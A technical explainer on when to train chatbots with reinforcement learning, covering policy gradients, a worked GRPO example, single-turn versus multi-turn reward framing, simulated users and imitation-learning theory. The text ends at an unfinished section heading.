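# When to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning: sequential tasks whose results are easier to judge than to specify

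## Reinforcement learning with a chatbot as the learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers first developed it on games, robots and control problems. Since 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it has also been a regular stage in building chatbots. It is more complicated than training on examples and can go wrong in more ways, so a developer has to ask whether a task calls for it.

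### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and starts again from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

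Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's billions of parameters until it is good at predicting a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. Nathan Lambert gives an example in the RLHF Book, his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a news item about faith-based organisations and a treaty on plant varieties. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

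In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the answers word by word. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and a good deal of style.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. A program that compares an answer with a known solution, or runs tests on it, is called a verifier. A model trained to predict people's preferences is called a reward model.

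The amount of training at each stage has varied widely between chatbots. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on roughly 10,000 examples in supervised fine-tuning and 31,000 prompts in reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples, then about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally only about 10,000 prompts in reinforcement learning with a verifier. For R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Leading laboratories have been increasing that share since.

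### The vocabulary, and what it means for a chatbot

Reinforcement learning has a small set of terms that predates chatbots. These terms apply to a chatbot in two ways, depending on whether one considers a single reply or a whole conversation.

| Term | General meaning | Within one reply | Across a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule by which a system picks its next action | The language model | The language model |
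| State | What the system has to go on when it picks | The prompt and the tokens written so far | Everything the user and the chatbot have written so far |
| Action | What it picks | The next token | The next message |
| Reward | The number for how good the result was | A score for the finished reply | A score for the conversation, or one for each message |
| Episode | One complete attempt | One prompt and one reply | From the user's first message to the point where the judge gives the reward |
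| Return | The sum of the rewards in an episode | Usually just the one score | The total over all messages |

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in which the chatbot writes a single reply. Each action adds a token to the end of the text and changes nothing else. The paper points out that, because the verifier scores only the finished text, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice per situation and no later consequences. The RLHF Book describes standard practice in the same way, treating the complete reply as one action and the prompt as drawn from a dataset, regardless of what the model wrote last time.

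This picture does not hold for conversations, because the next state also depends on the user's reply, which the developer does not control and can only partly predict. Clay and colleagues therefore leave conversations out of their experiments. They also note that a conversation of several turns can easily contain more than 10,000 token choices, while the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s handled sequences of 250 to 3,000 actions.

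In symbols, the return of an episode with rewards r₁ to r_T is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

In other fields, engineers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Chatbot training usually leaves the discount out. When the only reward comes at the end, the return is that one number, and it is still necessary to work out which earlier choices deserve credit for it (the credit assignment problem).

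### Correcting and grading

A teacher can respond to a pupil's essay by writing out a better one, or by putting a mark at the bottom. Supervised fine-tuning is training of the first sort. The example answer is there before the model writes anything, and it stays the same whatever the model would have written. Training lowers the quantity

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer and π(…) is the probability that the model gives that token after the ones before it. The sum is small when the model finds every token of the example likely.

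Reinforcement learning gives the model a mark that depends entirely on what it did and includes no correction. If a reply scores 0.6, the score alone doesn't show whether another reply could have scored 0.9 or what that reply would have looked like. So the model has to try different replies to the same prompt, including some that look unpromising, or it may never produce the better one. A mark is also hard to interpret on its own, because 0.6 is excellent if the model's other attempts scored 0.2 and poor if they scored 0.9.

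In reinforcement learning, a judge can mark a chatbot's answer even if nobody knew how to write that answer, but the mark carries less information than an example answer would. A 300-word example contains a target for every word, while a mark is one number for all 300.

### What the training maximises

The usual objective has two parts, a reward to raise and a drift to limit. In a notation close to Lambert's:

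J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is an answer sampled from the current model π, r is its reward, and E stands for the average over prompts and answers. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the copy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)],

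again averaged over answers from the current model. It is zero when the two models agree. The developer sets β, which fixes how much reward a given amount of drift has to earn.

For example, suppose only one reply to a prompt earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the starting model gives the rewarded reply one time in ten. A trained model that always gives it has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, while the average reward rises from 0.1 to 1, so the change is worthwhile. If the starting model gave the reply only once in a million tries, the penalty for always giving it would be 1.38, which would exceed the gain in reward.

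According to Clay and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the model's language fluent and discourages reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. If the judge is reliable anywhere, it is on the kind of text the starting model produced, so staying near that text is cautious. However, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), both on mathematics, drop the penalty, and *AgentMath* does so to let the model explore more freely. Dropping it is easier to defend when a program checks the final answer than when a reward model estimates what people would like.

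### The update

To raise the average reward, the training procedure needs to know which way to move the parameters. It cannot simply differentiate the judge, who may be a person or a program that returns only right or wrong. The way round this is to differentiate the model's probabilities instead. For one prompt the average reward is Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all possible answers. The rewards do not change when the parameters do; only the probabilities change. And since the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm,

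∇ Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)].

The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in which to move the parameters to increase the quantity that follows it. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it from a few samples. This gradient is called the policy gradient. To follow it, we sample an answer, find the direction that would make that answer more probable, and move the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

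As it stands the rule is noisy. If every answer earns between 0.7 and 0.9, every sampled answer gets a push upward, and the good ones win only because their pushes are slightly larger. Subtracting a baseline, some typical reward for the prompt, fixes this. The subtraction leaves the average direction unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and so a constant push on all of them cancels out. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage A, positive for answers better than usual and negative for worse ones, and the update becomes

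∇J = E[A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)],

with the KL penalty adding a pull back toward the starting model.

Supervised fine-tuning is closely related to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, describes both methods with one formula, a sum of terms of the form weight × ∇ log π(y | x). Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from a collection that people selected, and the weight is always 1. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and the weight can be large, small or negative.

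### One step, worked through

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, now among the most common ways to carry out this update. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward a prompt will typically earn, and use the prediction as the baseline. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

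Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model, sampled four times, answers 408, 398, 418 and 384. A verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

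The effect on the probabilities depends on their starting values. For example, the four sampled answers might each start at 10 percent, with the other 60 percent spread over answers that were not sampled. In a simple model, each answer is a single choice with its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, an update averaged over the group adds a quarter of each sampled answer's advantage to its score.

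| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 1.73 | 10% | 15.2% |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 10% | 8.5% |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 10% | 8.5% |
| 384 | 0 | −0.58 | 10% | 8.5% |
| All others | not sampled | none | 60% | 59.2% |

The correct answer's probability rises by about five percentage points, most of which come from the three wrong answers. Real training steps are far smaller, and a real model can't adjust each answer's probability separately. All answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that favors one solution also makes similar solutions more likely, including solutions to other questions. When GRPO scores only the finished answer, it also gives every token in that answer the same advantage. If the model reached 408 despite a muddled line, the tokens in that line still receive an advantage of 1.73.

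The size of the change also depends on how sure the model already was. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a single token. If the model gives the token a probability of 1 − ε, with ε small, one update changes that probability by about ηAε², where η is the step size. If the token is one of N equally likely candidates, the change is about ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N). A token at 99 percent therefore moves by 0.0001 × ηA, while one of two equally likely candidates moves by 0.25 × ηA, or 2,500 times as much. The paper also shows that when an update lowers a token's probability, the lost probability goes mainly to other candidates that were already likely, so penalizing a wrong answer does little for the right one unless the right one was already likely.

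*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains that when rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on q, the share of correct answers in the group. A correct answer gets √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one −√(q/(1 − q)); at q = 0.25 these are the 1.73 and −0.58 above. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The rarer correct answers are, the larger their advantage. A single correct answer in a group of 64 gets about 7.9, while each correct answer gets 1 in a group where half are correct. Some researchers regard this as a bias and would not divide by the standard deviation. Lambert objects in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of his book, that leaving out the division gives less weight to hard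 questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the model can learn most from.

Other sources may calculate the standard deviation differently. A course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by one less than the number of answers. In its example, four of eight answers are correct and the standard deviation is 0.53, where the method above would give 0.5. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the course's method gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. As long as the group size stays fixed, the effect is the same as a slightly smaller step.

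Full GRPO also has a safeguard for when developers take several update steps on the same batch of answers. By the second step, the model has changed slightly since it wrote them, so GRPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit, say 20 percent, in the direction that the advantage pushes it, the token stops contributing to the update. *DeepSeekMath* reports only one update per batch, so the limit had no effect in its experiments. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and set the weight of the KL penalty at 0.04.

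Their results are consistent with training shifting probability among answers the model could already give. When they sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, the trained model did better than the one it started from. But the chance that at least one of the sampled answers was right did not improve.

### When developers reach for it

The usual advice is to consider reinforcement learning when a task meets three conditions. First, early choices affect later ones, so a message that looks good by itself can lead to a bad result. Second, nobody can write down the best behaviour or demonstrate it well enough for a model to copy. Third, people or programs can still tell good results from bad ones.

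Suppose a user pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version without naming the job. The chatbot can cut the letter straight away, guessing which parts the employer will care about, or it can ask what the job is. If it cuts, the user gets a shorter letter at once, but it may lack the paragraph that would have won the interview. If it asks, the user loses a little time and patience, perhaps unnecessarily, since the letter may only need fewer adjectives. The state at this point is the request and the letter, and the action is the chatbot's next message. The episode runs until the user has a letter to send or gives up, and the reward is the judge's score for the episode. Whether asking is the better choice depends partly on how the user would reply.

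## Checking whether earlier choices affect later ones

Whether a chatbot task meets the first condition for reinforcement learning depends on what one counts as a choice. If each token counts as a choice, every task meets the condition, because a chatbot writes one token at a time and every token depends on the ones before it.

### Tokens, answers and turns

Suppose a chatbot sends four messages of 250 tokens each in a conversation. If each token is an action, the chatbot makes 1,000 choices. If each whole answer is an action, every message is a separate problem with a single choice, and the conversation so far is the prompt. If each turn is an action, the chatbot makes four linked choices, because each message affects what the user writes next. The whole-answer and turn views both treat a message as one action, but the reward covers only the message itself in the whole-answer view and everything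 that follows it in the turn view.

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on making this kind of training more stable, defines the token and whole-answer versions for a single reply. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, separates single-step from multi-step tasks by their horizon, the number of steps in an episode. The horizon is 1 if the episode ends with the model's first response and greater than 1 if the model has to act again on whatever comes back. Developers can also combine the views. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes two levels of decision. The policy chooses how to respond in a turn at the higher level and writes that response token by token at the lower one.

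### The bandit argument

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined the token-level formulation that DeepSeek used for R1. Like Clay and colleagues, they argue that it amounts to a contextual bandit, which they attribute to two assumptions built into the formulation.

If we assume that each token only extends the text, then all the randomness comes from the model's own draws, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. A chess player must see the opponent's move before replying, but a model writing a proof receives no outside information between the first token and the last. Drawing 250 tokens one by one therefore has the same effect as drawing one complete answer from the set of all possible answers.

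The other assumption is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage A, as in GRPO. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so

Σ A ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = A ∇ log π(y | x).

The sum of the updates for 250 separate choices (left side) equals the update for a single choice of a whole answer (right side).

GRPO in its original form also divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token answer but only 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer. Samineni and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. They attribute growing length mainly to the way training divides the reward,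 whereas DeepSeek had taken it as a sign that its model was learning to reflect and check its work. Their explanation is probably incomplete, because dividing by length favours short correct answers, yet correct answers also grew slightly in their experiment.

The argument shows that a task is not necessarily sequential just because the model writes many tokens, but it does not show that the training is useless. In the same experiments, GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 22.7 to 78.2 percent, although repeated fine-tuning on the model's own checked answers did nearly as well.

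Early tokens can still matter. If a model sets up the wrong equation in its second line, most ways of finishing the solution will fail. *ShiQ* (2025) estimates a value for each unfinished answer in the same append-only problem, but notes that bandit methods could also solve it. A developer who ignores the unfinished answers may train less efficiently, but is still training for the right goal, a high score for the finished text.

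### Credit assignment

The standard way to assign credit to a single action is to compare two averages. Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and then carrying on with the current policy. V(s) is the average return from s before the policy has picked an action. The difference between them is the advantage of that one action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

To estimate the advantage of a line in a mathematical solution, one could restart the model many times from just before the line and many times from just after it. If 60 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second reach the right answer, the line has an advantage of −0.5. GRPO with one final reward does not make this measurement and gives every token in the solution equal credit.

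Giving every action equal credit causes more trouble as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives the example of a model that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then dozens of correct ones. A single score for the episode penalises all the calls equally. The error averages out over many episodes because correct calls also occur in successful ones, but this takes more samples when episodes are longer.

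Some methods assign credit step by step instead. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes one of them, GiGPO, which finds situations that recur across several attempts and compares what the model did each time. This works when a model is browsing a website and can reach the same page by two routes, but not when the state is the full text so far, because two different openings never lead to the same text. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) proposes replacing the text history with a compact state that holds only what matters for the next step, and reports that performance improved past a plateau.

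### What the user's reply changes

During a conversation, the chatbot receives new information from the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) describes the user as the transition function, the rule that turns the current state and the chatbot's message into the next state. Users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The chatbot sees only what they have written, not what they want, so a message can be worth sending just for the information in the reply.

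In the earlier example, a user pastes in a cover letter and asks for a shorter version without naming the job. The numbers that follow are invented. A satisfied user is worth 1, and cutting the letter at once satisfies the user 40 percent of the time. Asking about the job first satisfies the user 80 percent of the time, but subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. A judge who sees only the first message gives the shortened letter 0.7, because it looks like finished work, and gives the question 0.3.

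| First message | Score for that message alone | Chance of a satisfied user | Cost of asking | Return for the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened letter | 0.7 | 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Question about the job | 0.3 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the chatbot currently asks half the time, its average return is 0.55. Asking has an advantage of 0.15 and cutting has one of −0.15, so training on whole conversations makes questions more common. With the first-message scores, the average is 0.5, asking has an advantage of −0.2 and cutting has one of 0.2, so training makes questions rarer. The chatbot would only learn the wrong habit more reliably with more data. Ignoring the intermediate states of a single reply reduces efficiency, but ignoring the later turns of a conversation can change which behaviour training rewards.

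The advantage of asking also depends on how people respond. Suppose a share h of users give a useful answer, and the rest leave the chatbot no wiser, so that its cut satisfies them 40 percent of the time as before. The return on asking is then

0.8h + 0.4(1 − h) − 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.4h,

which exceeds 0.4 only if h is above 0.25.

### Judging a message by what follows it

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary preference data contain this mistake. People who rank candidates for the next message may prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question that leaves the job unfinished. Zhang and colleagues therefore used simulated users to reply to each clarifying question, let the model answer, and labelled the question by whether the user got the expected answer.

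Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions from Google searches, many of which had several possible meanings. Three models trained on the new labels scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 on F1, which measures how well the given answers match the expected ones. The same models scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when trained on labels from a reward model that had learned from single-turn preferences. All of these models asked a question every time, so the comparison tests their choice of question, and F1 does not count the time users spend answering. When they let the first model choose whether to ask, it asked in 56 percent of cases and scored 24.3.

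In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead. After each candidate message, a language model playing the user continued the conversation for up to three more turns, and the message's reward was the average score of the resulting conversations. The score counted task success and how engaging the exchange was, with a deduction for length.

One of their cases closely resembles the cover letter. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and dropped common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply asked about the user's preferences. A judge of helpfulness scored the immediate code higher. A test of the code gave both replies zero, since one had the wrong code and the other had none. The question scored well above the code when the replies were judged by looking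 two or three turns ahead.

In simulation, training on these look-ahead rewards worked better than training on immediate ones. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher and time spent was 10.4 percent lower with the trained model than with the starting model. But this study did not include a model trained on immediate rewards, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

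The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent for the starting model, and for 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent. Training with a simulated user who patiently answers every question could cause this, since h would then be close to 1.

### Training against simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They used GRPO to train copies of a small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, changing only the simulated user between copies. Each conversation lasted at most five exchanges. Two judge models then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, with access to a statement of the user's goal that the assistant never saw.

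All the simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was the model prompted to play a user with a given goal. A second version opened with a real person's first message, and a third was given a personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

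In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they chose between side-by-side replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose. The assistant trained against the simplest role-player won 50.6 percent of its comparisons with the starting model (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so there was no detectable gain. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned user won 58.1 percent of its comparisons with the starting model (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent of those with the assistant trained against the role-player (53.4 to 61.1).

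The assistant trained with the role-player improved mainly at talking to role-players. Judges gave it 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the role-player and 72.9 when it talked to the fine-tuned simulated user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. In a further comparison, the gap between this assistant and one trained with a role-player widened in later turns, as the follow-up messages became harder to handle. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned user produced a better one.

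The kind of task mattered too. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met more of the graders' criteria than the one trained with the role-player. The gap was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on solving the problem and less on dealing with the user.

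In an appendix, they compare this with single-turn training, which needs no simulated user. They took real conversations, cut them off after each user message, and had the assistant write the next reply, which the judges scored immediately.

| Training | WildBench wins against the starting model | Wins with human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with a real first message | 59.9% | no trial |
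| Role-player with a personality | 61.3% | no trial |
| User fine-tuned on real conversations | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Single-turn, on real conversations | 67.9% | no trial |

On WildBench, single-turn training beat training with any of the role-players and tied with training with the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3 percent of their direct comparisons. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user was ahead under all five simulated users, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. As Suh and colleagues note, WildBench favours single-turn training. It scores one reply to a fixed conversation, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a question that would help later in the conversation.

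The human study has a related weakness, because participants chose between two next messages and neither assistant ever carried a conversation alone. The 58.1 percent therefore measures a preference for messages in context, not the return of a whole conversation. The study also left out the single-turn assistant, so the evidence here that multi-turn training beats single-turn training is an advantage of a point or two in judge models' scores. A developer who has real conversations but no realistic simulated user would do better to start with single-turn training than with training against a role-player.

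Newer and larger models still do not role-play users reliably. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of real users, but with 82.4 to 84.4 percent when leading commercial models played the user. Purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 percentage points of the human figure. Phan and colleagues also trained agents against their own simulator. When tested with nine other simulated users, these agents did better than agents trained against GPT-5.5, but this comparison did not include real users.

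In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use one model to play every participant in a conversation. They divide the final reward first among turns and then among the tokens in each turn, which keeps training steadier in long dialogues. In role-played social situations, their model outperformed one trained on scores for individual utterances. But GPT-5 supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so some of the lead may reflect GPT-5's biases as a judge.

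### Single-turn tools for a multi-turn problem

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta et al., 2025) shows how to train for later turns without simulating them during training. A developer deploys the current chatbot, records complete conversations with their outcomes, and trains a reward model to predict the return that followed each message, given the message and the conversation before it. This prediction is an estimate of Q, which ordinary single-turn GRPO then uses as its reward. The developer deploys the improved chatbot and repeats the process. In the cover-letter example, the reward model would learn to predict a return of about 0.7 for the question and about 0.4 for the immediate cut.

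The method relies on a classical theorem. If in every state the new policy's messages have an average Q, measured under the old policy, at least as high as the old policy's own messages, then the new policy's expected return over whole conversations is at least as high too. This is because the expected return cannot fall if the new policy writes only the first message and the old one writes the rest. It cannot fall when the new policy writes the second message as well, and so on to the end. The guarantee assumes an accurate Q, which recorded conversations may not provide. For example, if the deployed chatbot never asks questions, the recordings contain no evidence about what happens when it does.

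In the experiments, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model played six negotiation games, with four rounds of 400 conversations in each game. For comparison, the researchers also ran GRPO with a discount factor of zero, so each message earned credit only for its immediate reward. The figures are average returns on new scenarios, with later agreements worth less.

| Game | Immediate reward only | Predicted later return |
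|---|---|---|
| Haggling over a used item | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.55 | 0.65 |

All six games take several turns, but looking ahead made almost no difference in two of them. It helped most in three games with several things to trade. In two of those, dividing the books and negotiating the job offer, the trained model revealed its own priorities less often, used more of what its partner had said, and conceded minor points to gain on major ones. Each average comes from only three training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

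### A test for a particular task

The quickest check is whether anything outside the model responds between its first action and the reward. If a user asks a question, receives one answer and leaves, a developer can treat the whole answer as one action. If a user, a tool or a website replies in between, the next step is to measure whether considering later steps would change the model's choice.

The developer picks perhaps 50 points in real conversations at which the chatbot could reasonably do different things, and prepares two messages for each, such as a question and a direct answer. A judge scores each message without seeing what follows. The developer then continues each conversation 20 times from each message, using the same chatbot and the most realistic users available, and averages the returns. The quantity of interest is

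loss = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a₁),

where a₁ is the message that the judge of single messages preferred and a* is the one with the higher average return. The loss in the cover-letter example is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If that happens at 10 of the 50 points and the judge chooses correctly at the other 40, the average loss is 0.06.

With 20 continuations per message, the standard error of the difference in the cover-letter example is about 0.14, so the average over all 50 points is more reliable than the estimate at any one point. Picking the higher of two noisy averages also exaggerates the loss. To avoid this, the developer can use half the continuations to choose a* and the other half to measure the loss.

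If the average loss is near zero, scores for single messages lead to the right choices, and single-turn training is enough even for long conversations. If the loss is substantial, the reward has to cover what happens later, either through scores for whole conversations or through a model that predicts the later return. Before doing either, the developer should repeat the test with real people at a few of the points. In the cover-letter example, asking is worth 0.7 with a simulated user who always answers helpfully, but if only one real user in five does so, asking is worth 0.38 and the chatbot should cut the letter without asking.

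## Checking whether good answers can be specified or demonstrated

A developer can convey what a chatbot should do by writing rules, showing examples or scoring attempts. Rules take the least work because the chatbot can read them, and a line in the prompt such as "keep the letter under 200 words and use British spelling" often works without any training. Examples require someone who can write good answers, but a scorer only has to recognise them.

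Rules and examples are not enough for the cover letter from the earlier sections. A rule could require the chatbot to ask about the job whenever the letter doesn't name one. But under the numbers assumed there, asking is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of users give a useful answer, and the person writing the rule may not know what share do. An expert writing an example reply has to guess the same share, while a judge who sees how the conversation ended can assess the result without knowing it.

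### A backflip learned from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to get a high predicted reward. As the robot improved, the person compared new clips, mostly ones for which several versions of the reward model made different predictions.

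After 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. Each comparison supplies about one bit of information, so all 900 conveyed roughly as much as 112 characters of plain text. The robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, so the judges knew exactly what they wanted.

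A demonstration for the robot to copy was impractical because it would have to include the motor commands for every instant, and people cannot easily supply those for a body so unlike their own. Showing the robot what a backflip looks like is easier. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a method that rates how closely the robot's movement resembles one video and uses the rating as the reward. The robot still has to find the motor commands by trial and error.

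A formula was possible, but awkward. OpenAI published one that took two hours to write:

reward = roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × slide).

Here, roll is the speed of backward rotation, joint effort is how hard the motors drive the joints, and slide is backward movement. Training on this formula produced a backflip, though a much less elegant one than training on the comparisons did. The formula rewards things that go along with a backflip, but it has no term for grace or a clean landing.

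Christiano and colleagues also tried tasks that already had a formula, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to training on the formula itself. On one of them, human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the formula, apparently because people had been asked to favour a robot that was standing upright. The formula also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

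The backflip is a limited precedent for chatbots. A person writes an example answer in words, just as the model does, so the model can copy it directly. An argument against training a chatbot on examples therefore needs a reason other than the model being unable to copy them.

### Whether a copier's errors compound

The best-known theoretical objection to imitation comes from robotics. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the harm done by an imitator's small errors can grow with the square of the task's length. The imitator trains on situations that an expert reached. After a mistake, it may face a situation that the expert never reached, so it has no example to follow and makes more mistakes.

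Suppose an episode has T steps and the copier departs from the expert with probability ε at each step. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step from the first mistake onwards is lost. Step t survives only if the copier has made no mistake up to and including that step, so the chance of losing it is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ tε.

Adding this up over all T steps gives an expected loss of at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2,

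which is never more than T²ε. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected loss would be just Tε. With an error rate of 1 percent, the two cases compare as follows.

| Steps in the episode | Steps lost if the copier recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

Doubling the episode from 20 to 40 steps doubles the loss in the first case and multiplies it by 3.7 in the second.

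One remedy is to keep collecting examples from the expert instead of relying on a fixed set. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed *DAgger*, a method in which the copier acts, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and training continues on the enlarged set of examples. If a single mistake loses at most u steps when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the copier itself reaches. With u at 2, a 40-step episode loses at most 0.8 steps instead of 7.2. For a support chatbot, this would mean letting the model hold conversations and asking an experienced agent what to write at each turn.

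The worst case may also be rare. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, noticed that plain copying does perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. The theorem takes the error rate as given, whether or not a copier with good examples would have it. Even so, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on language models that operate websites, still cites the quadratic argument as a reason to be wary of copying a teacher's recorded actions.

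### Why log loss can avoid the problem

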